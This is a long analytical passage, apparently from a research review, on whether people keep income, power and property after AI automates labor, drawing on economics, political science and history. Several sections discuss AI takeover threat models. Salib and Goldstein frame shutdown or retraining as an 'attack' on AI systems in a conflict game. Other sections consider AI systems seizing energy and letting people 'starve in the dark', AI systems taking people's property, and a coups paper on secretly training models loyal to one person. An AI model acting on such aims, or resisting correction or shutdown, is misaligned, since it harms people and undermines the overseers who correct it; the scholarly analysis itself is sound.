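Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. He names several things that could keep wages up, including customers who prefer human workers and laws that protect human jobs. Even if wages fall that far, people could live on welfare, charity or investments, so he does not predict that they will starve. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect most people to become much better off through income other than wages.

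But Thompson's ruler can collect no tax from a worker whose only income is a wage below the cost of food. When land and energy are scarce, food becomes more expensive and clearing becomes more profitable, so the tax tends to shrink just as the gain from clearing grows. Thompson's model, however, holds the value of people's work steady and leaves out the gain from clearing.

### What happened to working horses

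Farm horses, for example, could still do some useful work when that work no longer paid for their upkeep. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, found that the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to less than 3.4 million in 1958. Meanwhile, the number of tractors on farms rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, according to Southeast AgNet (2026).

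A horse could pull a plow as well in 1958 as in 1920, but tractors reduced what a farmer would pay for its work. A 1943 study in the South found that using tractors instead of mules cut operating costs by up to half for some tasks. Horses and mules remained in use on small cotton and tobacco farms, which had too little land to make a tractor worth buying. But about two-thirds of the farms that still used the animals in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days that year. An animal needs feed all year, so a few days' work may not justify keeping it.

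Owners could have brought about much of this decline without killing healthy animals, simply by breeding fewer replacements, because it took 38 years, longer than most horses live. But slaughter did become common. Plants making animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, took 6 percent of the horses and mules that left farms in 1940 and about 49 percent in 1956. The figures do not show how many of these animals could still have worked. Some owners also kept animals for reasons other than work. In 1956, about 15 percent of the horses and mules on farms did no work or were only for riding.

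The comparison with horses is good evidence that comparative advantage does not guarantee a living, but much weaker evidence about what would happen to people. Horses could not own the land that fed them, learn a new trade or organize against their owners, and the owners decided how many foals were born. People whose ruler let them keep their farms and have children would be in a very different position.

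### Could trade pay better than conflict?

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient superintelligence that wants nothing from people. It would have little reason to rob them but could still do them great harm, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to stop, if the two sides could define and enforce the bargain cheaply enough. He argues that worse harm would give people more reason to find a way to pay. But it would not increase what they could offer, and a system that needs nothing from them has little reason to accept payment unless they own something it wants and cannot simply take.

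In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from an earlier stage, when people still control AI systems and can change the law. They model the conflict between people and AI systems as a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. An attack by people includes shutting an AI system down or retraining it, which the law lets its owner do at will. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Whatever one side does, the other does better by attacking, so both attack and end up with a third of what peace would have given them.

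A treaty would not solve this, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Courts could then enforce ordinary bargains, such as people supplying computing power in return for a vaccine. Each bargain is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 bargains each side has gained more from trade than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

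This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein think discounting would generally mean only that more bargains were necessary. But with a constant discount factor δ from one bargain to the next, an endless series of 3s is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If the sides trade once a year, they would have to be almost perfectly patient. If they trade every day, a yearly discount factor of about 0.8 is enough, so frequent trade would make the argument much more plausible.

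A bigger problem is that the attacker's gain is fixed at 5,000. An attacker who seized the other side's land and energy could keep using them. If those resources brought in 4 per round and trade would have brought in 3, trade would never catch up. As in Thompson's model, the result depends on leaving out what the winner could do with the loser's resources.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But these groups had work or goods to offer each other, so we can infer little from these findings about people whose work is worth less than their food.

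The two accept that their proposal would fail if people had nothing left to offer. An AI system might buy resources from people for a while, but once it had the ones it wanted, only their labor would give it a reason to keep trading. They think human labor could stay valuable for a long time, depending on what the AI system is short of. It can copy itself, so it will not be short of time. If it is short of chips, it gains by hiring people to look after its servers, because people do not need chips to live. If it is short of energy, it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and let people "starve in the dark", because people use energy too.

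The shortage of chips is probably the more temporary one, since factories can make more of them. Barnett expects land and energy to be the final limits. People could still earn a great deal before those limits mattered, though nobody knows how long that period would last.

Salib and Goldstein also restrict their model to AI systems of "moderate" power, for which attacking people is risky. They concede that a system that could reliably overpower humanity might neither need nor fear people. Even with contract rights, mutual attack remains a stable outcome in their model, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Their case for AI legal rights is therefore much stronger while people can still make an attack risky.

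## The view that people are spared because they can resist

Some scholars think rulers have responded less to what their subjects produced than to the trouble they could cause by rioting, striking or refusing to fight. If so, people who no longer worked would keep some protection for as long as they stayed dangerous. The evidence mostly concerns concessions such as votes, schools and welfare payments. It is less relevant to survival, because the rulers who made those concessions were probably not choosing between them and mass killing.

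### Why a frightened elite might share power

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson ask why nineteenth-century European elites gave the vote to people who would probably use it to tax them. An elite facing an angry crowd could have handed out money and kept power, but Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the crowd would not have trusted the offer. Revolts are possible only occasionally, for instance after a slump or a lost war. Once the danger passes, the elite has no more reason to pay, and the crowd can foresee this. With the vote, people can set taxes themselves even when they cannot revolt.

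Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later posted a correction to the paper, but an invented example is enough to show the reasoning. Suppose a poor household has 10 a year, or 20 in a year when the elite taxes itself as heavily as it can and hands out the money. A revolution would give the household 17 a year from then on, since fighting destroys some of what the rebels seize. With a discount factor of 0.9, revolution is worth 170 to the household, and democracy, which brings 20 every year, is worth 200. If the elite keeps power and pays only in years when a revolt is possible, and those years come up with probability q, a household that could revolt now expects

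20 + 9 × (10 + 10q) = 110 + 90q

If revolts are possible one year in ten, this comes to 119, which is below 170, so the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. If revolts are possible four years in five, it comes to 182, which is above 170, so the elite can prevent a revolt with money alone.

People who are nearly always a threat to their rulers may therefore receive payments but no political power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe. Bismarck gave German workers a welfare state, and democracy came only in 1919. Britain and France had weaker labor movements but extended the vote earlier.

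Riots preceded Britain's voting reforms of 1832 and 1867. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform, opposed universal suffrage and told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The 1867 act, which followed the Hyde Park riots of July 1866, raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Sweden's Conservatives conceded reform in 1918, during an economic crisis and with a revolution in nearby Russia. Much of what elites had feared then happened. British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900.

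It is easier to show from a study of four countries that elites were afraid than that fear was why they extended the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson do test their account against others. They doubt that new ideas about fairness won the vote for the poor, since Rousseau and Paine had readers across Europe long before Sweden and Germany extended it. But they accept this explanation for British women, whose campaign never threatened a revolution and whose votes promised little redistribution from rich to poor. Elites may act out of conviction when they have little to lose, but make larger concessions mainly out of fear.

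In the model, the poor are dangerous because they can seize the elite's property, whether or not they work for the elite. Automation would give them more reason to do so, since a household without wages has less to lose and the machines would be worth more.

But the model also assumes that any revolt in a year of danger succeeds, that the elite can respond only by paying or by sharing power, and that nobody can take the vote back. The last assumption failed in France. The revolution of 1848 brought in universal male suffrage, but new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power the next year. Automated police and soldiers would undermine the other two assumptions. Buying off the household in the example costs the elite 10 in a dangerous year. If machines could keep it quiet for 3, an elite that cared only about money would buy the machines.

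### Whose support a ruler needs

No ruler governs alone, so a ruler has to keep some people happy even if the rest are helpless. Selectorate theory, developed by the political scientists Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, starts from this point. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in power. It might be a few generals in a dictatorship or about half the voters in a democracy.

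The size of the coalition affects how a ruler spends money. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 to spend on staying in office, and can either divide it among supporters or build a water system worth 3 to every person in the country. With 10 supporters, the ruler would divide the money, because each supporter would get 100. With 1,000 supporters, each would get only 1, so the ruler would do better to build the water system. People outside the coalition would then get clean water too, though the ruler has no interest in them.

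A dictator relies on loyalists to suppress opponents. In an article written during the Arab uprisings of 2011, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe this as messy, unpleasant work that loyalists will do only for good pay. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, they describe two other ways a ruler who fears revolution can reduce the danger. The ruler can spend more on the public, or cut back the freedoms that let people organize, such as a free press and the right to assemble.

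*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* argues that the choice depends partly on where the government gets its money. People who cannot meet, travel or exchange news also tend to do less business, so a ruler who relies on their taxes loses revenue by restricting them. A ruler who relies on oil loses much less, and one who relied on the output of data centers might lose nothing.

If this is right, automation would hurt ordinary people in two ways. Income from machines would make repression cheaper and give the ruler more money to share among supporters. Machines that did the work of officers, tax collectors and clerks would also reduce the number of supporters the ruler had to pay.

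The historical record is less clear than the theory. For *Behind the Throne*, Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 country experts to judge who had kept some 2,000 regimes in power between 1789 and 2020. Autocracies had smaller support coalitions than democracies on average, but these varied a great deal, and formal institutions explained only part of the variation. Earlier tests of selectorate theory used institutions as a stand-in for coalition size, so they probably contain a lot of error.

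The same data show autocrats drawing support from larger and more varied groups over the twentieth century. States also came to need more factory workers, clerks and soldiers, so rulers may have courted more people because they depended on them. But mass parties and nationalism spread during the same period and could have had the same effect. In related work, Knutsen and colleagues found that regimes with urban workers among their supporters expanded welfare programs more than others, including for people outside the working class.

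### Mass armies

Soldiers are the clearest case of people a ruler both needs and has reason to fear. In the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), the economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that European elites began to provide public goods and took less for themselves when they replaced mercenaries with conscripts who had to be willing to fight. Scheve and Stasavage link the twentieth century's mass wars to more progressive taxes.

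In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) studied why mass armies arose and later declined. They collected figures on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and compared 443 country-years of war. They found that army sizes jumped after 1859, when armies first made major use of railroads and could feed far more men in the field. Wartime armies were about 2 million men larger after that date, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. They found no general jump after the French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the nation in arms. After 1970, as missiles and guided weapons spread, the share of the population under arms fell by 2 percentage points. The version published in 2014 gives the same explanation.

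The evidence for the fall after 1970 comes from few wars, and missiles arrived alongside nuclear weapons and many other changes, so their effect is hard to isolate. Still, the fall suggests that governments stopped wanting mass armies once technology could replace them, decades before anyone had AI that could fight.

Voting rights did not expand and shrink with conscription. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, but introduced conscription only in 1916. Prussia had a form of universal conscription from 1813 and no democracy for another century. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the people it no longer drafted. Military service may have helped people win rights in some countries, but it was not the only way to win them, and people kept them after the need for mass armies had passed. Those people still worked, however,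 so their labor may have protected their rights after their military service no longer did.

### Strikes and refusals

The sociologist Adaner Usmani agrees with Acemoglu and Robinson about the struggle between rich and poor, but not about how the poor win it. In Marxist Sociology Blog's *Democracy and the class struggle* (2019), he argues that the poor get their power from being able to stop the work that the rich get their wealth from, and much less from the chance of a sudden uprising. He measured this power by the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport, where labor movements have been strong. He found that, across dozens of countries and much of the modern era, countries became more democratic as that share grew, other things being equal, and that a powerful class of landlords held democracy back.

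Protest movements show a similar pattern. Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *Who Revolts?*, recorded who dominated the major movements against governments around the world from 1900 to 2006. Democracy was most likely to follow when industrial workers led, and this result held up well against other explanations. The evidence for movements led by the urban middle class was mixed. Their summary of the study, *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), adds that revolts led by peasants rarely brought democracy.

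The result for peasants does not fit a simple link between labor and power, because being necessary helped only people who could withhold their work together. Rulers of agrarian states depended on peasants for food, yet peasants seldom had much leverage. They lived far apart, and a family that refused to bring in the harvest would go hungry before the ruler did. Industrial workers, by contrast, could meet every day, had unions to organize them, and could halt a railroad or a mine within hours.

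Tunisia and Bahrain both faced mass protests in early 2011, with opposite results. In Tunisia, trade unionists called strikes in one region after another as the protests spread. The army did not rescue President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, who fled on January 14. Accounts differ over whether he ever ordered the army to fire. Organized labor was later part of the group of civic organizations that won the 2015 Nobel Peace Prize for helping Tunisia toward democracy.

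In Bahrain, an unusually large share of citizens protested, and unions there called strikes too. But the Sunni monarchy had kept most of the Shia majority out of the army and police, and had recruited many police abroad. These forces had few ties to the protesters and did not desert. In March, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent troops and police, and the government cleared the protesters' camp. Employers dismissed thousands of people for joining the strikes and protests. They could do this because foreigners held most of the jobs and oil funded most of the government's budget.

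Bahrain's monarchy has less need than most rulers for its own citizens as workers or soldiers. It jailed opponents, dozens of people died in the unrest, and in later years the government stripped hundreds of their citizenship. But it did not expel the Shia majority or try to kill them. Without the power to resist, Bahrainis lost their hopes of political change, and some lost their freedom or their lives, but most went on living where they were. Sectarian distrust and foreign help also set Bahrain apart from Tunisia, so comparing the two countries cannot show how much it mattered where Bahrain's soldiers came from.

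Tunisians also lost some of what they had won. President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021 and has since taken more power for himself, even though the country still needs its workers.

### How much of this power is labor?

People can make trouble in several ways, and a ruler needs them to do something in only some of these.

| Way of resisting | What the ruler must need from people | What could weaken it |
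|---|---|---|
| Striking | Their work | Machines that do the work |
| Refusing to shoot or arrest | Their service as soldiers or police | Weapons and robots that need no crew |
| Refusing or leaking orders in government offices | Their service as officials | AI systems that do the paperwork |
| Blocking roads and squares | Nothing | Surveillance and automated policing |
| Sabotage and armed revolt | Nothing | Surveillance and automated guards |

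The first three kinds of resistance are forms of labor, or of withholding it. Crowds may depend on labor more than they seem to, while sabotage looks independent of it. A few hundred soldiers with machine guns can usually clear a square full of unarmed people. Crowds have often won because the soldiers refused, or because the ruler was not sure they would obey. Against a force with no human soldiers, a crowd would have to rely on its own ability to do damage.

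A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much protection refusal might give. Suppose a ruler needs 100 units to carry out a massacre, each has a 2 percent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If the units decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 percent. If machines let the ruler do it with 5 units, the chance rises to about 90 percent. Real units do not decide independently, because soldiers watch one another and both refusal and obedience can spread. Rulers also pick reliable units for the worst work. Still, the calculation suggests that a ruler could remove most of this protection without automating the whole army.

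Sabotage could remain a threat after the end of human labor more easily than strikes could. An economy of machines would still have power lines, cooling systems and cables, and a few determined people could damage them. The threat gives a ruler a reason to avoid provoking people, much as the expected cost of a war does in economic models of mass killing. But it deters the ruler only if people stop attacking when they are treated well; otherwise it only makes them harder to control.

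On this evidence, I expect most of the power that won votes in the past to shrink as human labor becomes less needed, and a smaller part to remain.

 

### Automated force

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could replace the many soldiers, officials and others whose cooperation a coup now requires, so that a very small group would be enough. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

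Davidson and his coauthors describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could fill the armed forces and ministries with AI systems that obey the leader personally, whatever the law requires. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and that model could pass the loyalty on to later models it helped build, including those in military equipment. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and develop weapons faster than anyone else could respond.

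All three routes lead to control of a state. The argument doesn't establish what the new rulers would do to everyone else, or that they would have a motive for killing. But if it is right, these rulers would no longer face the chance of refusal, which has protected people even from rulers who had such a motive.

By late 2026, armed forces and police had automated parts of this work but left much of it to people, and no government policed a city with machines alone. Military software sorts through images and signals to suggest targets, and some drones can steer themselves over the last stretch of a flight after losing contact with their pilots. Police forces use software to match faces and read license plates. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade reported attacking Russian positions near Kharkiv with only drones and ground robots, but people operated the machines remotely, and others had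 to repair and load them.

Refusal is still possible, though fewer people may be in a position to refuse. A drone pilot can decline to fire, as a rifleman can, but may never see the crowd up close or hear its appeals. As machines take over more of the work, the people whose refusal matters are increasingly engineers, technicians and the staff of companies that supply the software. A ruler could find it easier to choose and pay a few thousand of them than to keep a conscript army loyal.

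### What could still hold a ruler back

AI may help ordinary people as well. It could help them organize, expose abuses and defend themselves against hacking, and cheap drones have already let weaker armies destroy expensive tanks. Whether this offsets what rulers gain from AI depends on who controls the systems. A ruler who can switch off people's access to computing during a protest can take away these benefits when people most need them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's reasoning about the press applies here too, since a government that depends on taxes from people's work would lose money by cutting them off, while one that gets its revenue from its own machines might not. People who own their equipment and can run AI on it without permission would be harder to cut off.

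When an elite is divided, one faction might also seek the public's support. Some historians explain Britain's 1867 reform this way, arguing that the Conservative leader Disraeli gave workers the vote in the hope that they would support him in return. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt this because the act increased the number of voters by 145 percent in the towns, where Disraeli's party was weak, and by 45 percent in the counties, where it was strong, and the party lost the next election. They think both parties expected unrest to lead to reform and competed over its terms.

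Even if they are right about 1867, rival politicians have a reason to court voters in any country where the loser of an election leaves office. A retired voter's ballot counts as much as a miner's. This protection lasts only as long as elections decide who rules. If rival factions each had automated forces and settled their disputes by fighting, popular support would be worth much less to them.

Threats from within the elite do not reliably make rulers more generous, either. Smith (2023) finds that the direction of institutional change depends on whether the masses or other elites pose the greater threat to a leader. When both are dangerous, leaders have to gamble on which is worse, and institutions become volatile.

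Foreign governments could make a ruler more or less likely to spare the population. A state facing a strong rival has reason not to make enemies of its own people, who could pass secrets to the rival or sabotage the power supply even if the state had no use for them as soldiers. In Bahrain, though, the neighboring states that intervened supported the ruler.

### What would settle the question

Workers' movements have usually had numbers, organization and the power to stop production, so it is hard to tell which of these frightened rulers. Researchers could compare strikes with protests of similar size by well-organized groups that could not stop production, such as pensioners, students or people without jobs. *Mass Mobilization in the Modern Era* (Dahl, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) could help, because it records the size, tactics and social makeup of 1,452 movements from 1789 to 2019. If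 movements without economic leverage did nearly as well as strikers, people could hope to keep much of their power after they stopped working. If those movements succeeded mainly where soldiers deserted, that hope would depend on who or what replaced the soldiers.

Automation of the police and army offers a more direct test, because countries will adopt it at different times. If governments that automate early begin to answer protests with more force and fewer concessions than similar governments that still rely on recruits, that would be strong evidence that the risk of police and soldiers refusing orders had been holding them back, especially if the change came while their economies still needed workers. Governments already planning to repress people will probably buy the machines first, and researchers would have to allow for that.

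## The view that law and ownership can protect people who do not work

Rich countries spend more on pensioners than on almost any other group, even though pensioners cannot strike and few governments fear that they will revolt. Some economists conclude that people can live on claims, meaning anything that entitles its holder to income regardless of work. A claim could be a company share, which pays the same dividend whether its owner is a retired miner or a banker. It could also be a pension, a piece of land, or a vote that helps decide whom the state taxes and whom it pays.

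But someone has to enforce a claim, so the view depends on whether the people or systems that control courts and police would still have a reason to enforce it.

### Support for people past working age

In 2023, the average rich democracy spent 9.4 percent of GDP on old-age and survivors' programs, including long-term care, according to OECD's *Old-age pensions*. That was about 21 percent of all government spending. Cash pensions alone grew from 6.7 percent of GDP in 2000 to 8.1 percent in the latest figures from OECD's *Public expenditure on pensions*. Greece and Italy spend about 16 percent of GDP on them.

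Penn Wharton Budget Model's *How Federal Spending is Distributed by Age* (2026) traces $2.7 trillion of U.S. federal spending in fiscal year 2025 to people aged 65 and older, or 62 percent of the spending that goes to particular age groups. Working-age adults received 28 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for children and young adults. A government that cared only about future tax revenue would favor the young. The federal figures exaggerate the gap, because states and towns pay for most American schools, but so much spending on retirees is still hard to explain as an investment in labor.

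There are at least four other explanations. Retirees vote, and so do people who will soon retire. If pensions stopped, workers would have to support their parents or watch them become poor. Many people also feel that retirees have earned their pensions. But when governments expanded pensions in the 1960s and 1970s, they let retirees draw more than they had paid in, so past contributions explain this feeling better than they explain the size of the pensions.

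The fourth explanation is that workers expect to grow old themselves. Suppose a worker pays 10 a year from age 25 to 65, then draws 25 a year for 20 years. At 50, she has 150 left to pay and 500 to collect, so she would lose money if the system ended. At 25, she has 400 left to pay, and with interest she might do better saving the money herself. Older workers therefore have a selfish reason to side with retirees.

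Some of these reasons would survive automation better than others. Votes would still count as long as elections decided who ruled. The first people to lose their jobs would have paid taxes for years, but their grandchildren might never have paid any. Neither the owner of a robot company nor an AI system would expect to need a state pension. Family ties would protect the owner's relatives more than anyone else. So today's pensions are better evidence of how the first generation without work would be treated than of how later ones would be.

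Pension systems are also under strain, even though most adults still work. Rich countries had 22 people aged 65 or older for every 100 aged 20 to 64 in 2000, and 33 in 2025. The OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025) projects 52 by 2050. Governments have mostly responded by trimming pensions. Austria and Belgium now give smaller increases to people with large pensions. Denmark will raise its retirement age to 70 in 2040, but making people work longer helps only while someone wants to employ them.

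The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks people could live alongside AI systems much as retirees live alongside taxpayers. In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, he estimates that an American with a six-figure income gives up roughly 20 percent of it to old people. She pays, even if she has no special affection for retirees, because breaking the law or emigrating would be worse. She might leave if the tax rate were 99 percent, so Patel argues that AI systems should also get terms they can tolerate.

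A reader replied that groups that lost all their economic power but kept their political power seem rare or nonexistent. Retirees are only a partial counterexample because they have not had to rely on a state run by strangers. Their children and former colleagues still run the tax offices, courts and police.

### Why the powerful might keep the law

Powerful people also need property law, because they have to protect what they own from one another. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 essay on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that such law could protect humans even from robots far more capable than they are. He compared humans to a retiree choosing a country to live in, who cares little whether the locals value her skills but a great deal whether they steal. Hanson expected that if robots used the same law with people as they used among themselves, people's "retirement income"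 would buy a comfortable place in a very rich world.

Assadi gives a modern version of the argument in *The case for AI property rights*. Alaska's private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could change the constitution, take it, and win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they don't, mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards and the economy would collapse. He therefore proposes letting AI systems own property, so that they would have something to lose too. Salib and Goldstein's similar proposal relied on AI systems wanting to buy human labor, whereas Assadi's could work after people had nothing left to sell.

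The argument requires that seizing ordinary people's property would endanger the companies' own property enough to outweigh the gain. In an invented example, ten AI companies each own 100 units of wealth, and ordinary people own 50 between them. If the companies seize the 50 and split it equally, each gains 5. Each company would be worse off if the precedent raised its own risk of later losing everything by more than 5 percentage points. If the risk rose by only 1 point, because everyone saw ordinary people as a separate case, each company would gain 5 for an expected loss of 1.

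If people owned only 5 in total, each company would gain just 0.5, and even the smaller risk would deter it. Modest claims may therefore be safer than large ones. But if machines could make people's land worth 500, the companies would again have a strong reason to take it.

Assadi accepts that a single AI system able to defeat everyone else would have no reason to keep property law, since it would have no partners to frighten by seizing property. Systems that could coordinate almost perfectly might not need it either. He thinks AI will more likely spread gradually through companies that also include people, which would make it harder to separate human owners from everyone else. But rulers and majorities have often drawn such lines, and the protection fails once the powerful feel sure that they will not be among those excluded.

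### Who would own the machines

Even perfectly secure property would not protect people who own nothing. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (late 2025), Trammell and Patel examine the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital used to lower its returns and raise wages. A third hammer, for example, adds little when a worker has only two hands. Once robots can use the hammers, this check on inequality disappears, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the robots.

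About 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and as of 2022 about 42 percent owned no stocks. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would produce little in an automated economy. Land would not help most people soon either, because income from natural resources is only about 5 percent of world income. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep tax on the capital of the rich, preferably worldwide, could keep inequality from becoming extreme.

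They expect such a tax to be easier to justify than today's taxes, as long as democracy lasts, because the state would no longer have to reward hard work. The tax also wouldn't depend on the owners' goodwill, since a state can seize a factory whose owner refuses to pay. Owners also need the state, because a title to a factory is worth little without police and courts to defend it.

Owners could still move their capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax, so she puts all new investment in the other. If she earns 5 percent a year, the other country will have twice as much of her capital after about a decade. If she earns 100 percent, this will take a year at most. Robot factories would not need skilled workers nearby, so they could be built almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel also worry that a country that attracted enough of them could outgrow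 the rest of the world and become too powerful to punish.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labor's share of income will fall to zero. That would require machines to replace people perfectly at every task, or capital to keep growing faster than labor without limit. Capital could do that only if its returns always covered obsolescence and still left savers with perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year. Rapid progress makes this harder because chips become obsolete sooner. Albrecht thinks capital's share might settle at 60 or 70 percent, and that until then a capital tax would hurt workers by leaving them with less equipment. This is a good reason to be careful about when to introduce the tax. But a lasting labor share is less reassuring about survival, since labor could keep some share of a huge economy while a day's wage bought less than a day's food.

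Other critics doubted that human property would survive at all. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson found it odd to imagine that such capable AI would still be subject to the property law of 2025. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi quoted the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared people's property titles to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Zvi added that if AI systems could own property, they would end up with nearly all of it, and he expected them to then take the rest from people while respecting one another's property. But he granted that if people stayed in control, a very small tax would support everyone in great comfort.

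People could also lose their share without any theft. The essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, like Duvenaud, compares them to landed aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution. Factories and railroads grew much faster than farm rents, and often belonged to newcomers who had started with little. Investors today would have the same trouble buying a share of everything, because the fastest-growing companies are often private. One commenter pointed out that nobles' heirs are still rich on average, and another replied that most of the old landowning class was no longer prominent.

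People's income can rise even as their share of the economy's capital falls. If their holdings grow by 5 percent a year and the economy's total capital grows by 20 percent, people who owned everything at the start will own less than 2 percent of it after 30 years, but their holdings will be more than four times as large. They would be richer as long as the prices of food and land rose more slowly than their holdings. However, they would have much less influence over the state that protected their property.

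### The expulsion of 1290

The crown protected England's medieval Jews and had a financial reason to do so. The ban on usury had left most moneylending to Jews, and the crown set up an office, the Exchequer of the Jewry, to take the profits. The office lasted almost 100 years, and Koyama (2010) argues in *The political economy of expulsion* that its collapse led to the Jews' expulsion from England.

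In 1275, Edward I forbade Jews to live by moneylending. The statute, which appears in The National Archives' *Jews in England in 1290*, also required every Jew over twelve to pay the king three pence a year. Even 3,000 people, a high estimate for the whole community by 1290, would have paid only £37.50 a year in total. The crown could impose other taxes, but decades of heavy demands had left the community much poorer.

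Edward meanwhile needed money. When he returned from Gascony in 1289, he owed £110,000 to Italian bankers, according to The Manchester Historian's *The Edict of Expulsion*. University of Oxford's *Why were the Jews expelled from England in 1290?* says that Parliament granted him a tax of £116,000 in 1290, the largest of the Middle Ages, in return for expelling the Jews. With a discount factor of 0.9, that was worth as much as receiving £11,600 every year, or about 300 times what the three-pence tax could have raised. The barons also wanted Edward to stop abuses by his officials, so the expulsion was probably only part of what they were paying for.

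Money may not have been the main motive for the expulsion. Mundill (1998), in *England's Jewish Solution*, puts more weight on the Jews' refusal to become Christians, and finds that they were turning to trade after 1275, so the crown could have kept taxing them as merchants. Some historians also think Jewish taxes had always been a small part of royal revenue. Falling revenue can explain why Edward was willing to give up the Jews, but not why his other subjects wanted them gone.

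### The removal of the Cherokee

The Cherokee lost their land while they were still productive. By the 1820s, many were settled farmers, and some owned mills or plantations worked by enslaved people. They adopted a written constitution in 1827, and treaties with the United States recognized their territory. But the federal government collected no regular taxes from them, so it would lose no revenue by removing them. White Georgians also wanted their land, especially after prospectors found gold there.

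In March 1832, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling and began giving the land to its own citizens by lottery, and President Andrew Jackson did not stop it. In December 1835, a small Cherokee faction signed a treaty giving up all Cherokee land in the East for $5 million, or roughly $300 a person. Most Cherokee opposed it, but the Senate approved it by a single vote. In 1838, soldiers rounded up those who had stayed. The government moved about 16,000 people west, and by a common estimate around 4,000 died.

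Assadi argues that Indian removal left even the United States worse off. Thomas Jefferson had expected Native Americans to take up modern farming and sell the land they no longer needed, and Assadi thinks this was working with the Cherokee. He blames Andrew Jackson's change of policy on racism and on the government's inability to keep settlers out. Afterwards, other tribes had less reason to trust American offers, which made later wars worse.

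Even if he is right about the cost, it did not restrain the people who gained. White Georgians won farms and gold lots, while soldiers and settlers elsewhere did much of the later fighting. Georgians also do not seem to have feared for their own titles, since so many entered the lottery for Cherokee land. This is a serious problem for the shared-law argument, because the Cherokee had the law on their side and could even win in the highest court.

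### When most citizens lose their economic weight together

Defenders of legal protection can reply that English Jews and the Cherokee were outsiders without votes. The Jews depended on the king's favor, and the Cherokee could not vote for Congress or Georgia's legislature. Retirees can vote, and they belong to the same families, and usually the same religion, as the people who would have to expel them. If automation put most citizens out of work within a few years, they would be most of the voters, and a party that promised to cut off their income would probably lose. Expelling most of a country's people would also be far harder than expelling a few thousand.

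The reply is persuasive as long as elections are free and the state obeys the winner. But pensioners have a larger working population with reasons to support them, which a majority without work would lack. Its income would have to come from a small group of owners or from the state's own machines. Its opponents could also target one group at a time. A government could begin with recent immigrants or an unpopular minority, or narrow the definition of a citizen, as Kuwait has done by withdrawing citizenship from some of its people.

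People would therefore do best to secure their claims early, while they still have savings and the police are still human. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares several kinds of claim. A basic income depends on the government continuing to pay it. A state investment fund, such as Norway's oil fund, can also collect dividends from companies abroad. Shares that citizens own directly give them votes in the companies and pay them without going through the state. At the extreme, each citizen could have a switch that shuts down some of the machines, which would restore something like the power to strike.

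Trammell and Ho do not think people necessarily need such switches. Rich countries already support many people whose work earns little, and each rich taxpayer has reason to pay because the others support a legal system that punishes tax cheats. They admit that owners could also sustain voluntary gifts by shunning anyone who stopped giving, and that nobody proposes to rely on this. Taxes are probably more reliable than gifts because courts and tax collectors enforce them. But both depend on enough powerful people continuing to punish those who stop contributing.

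### Evidence that could settle the matter

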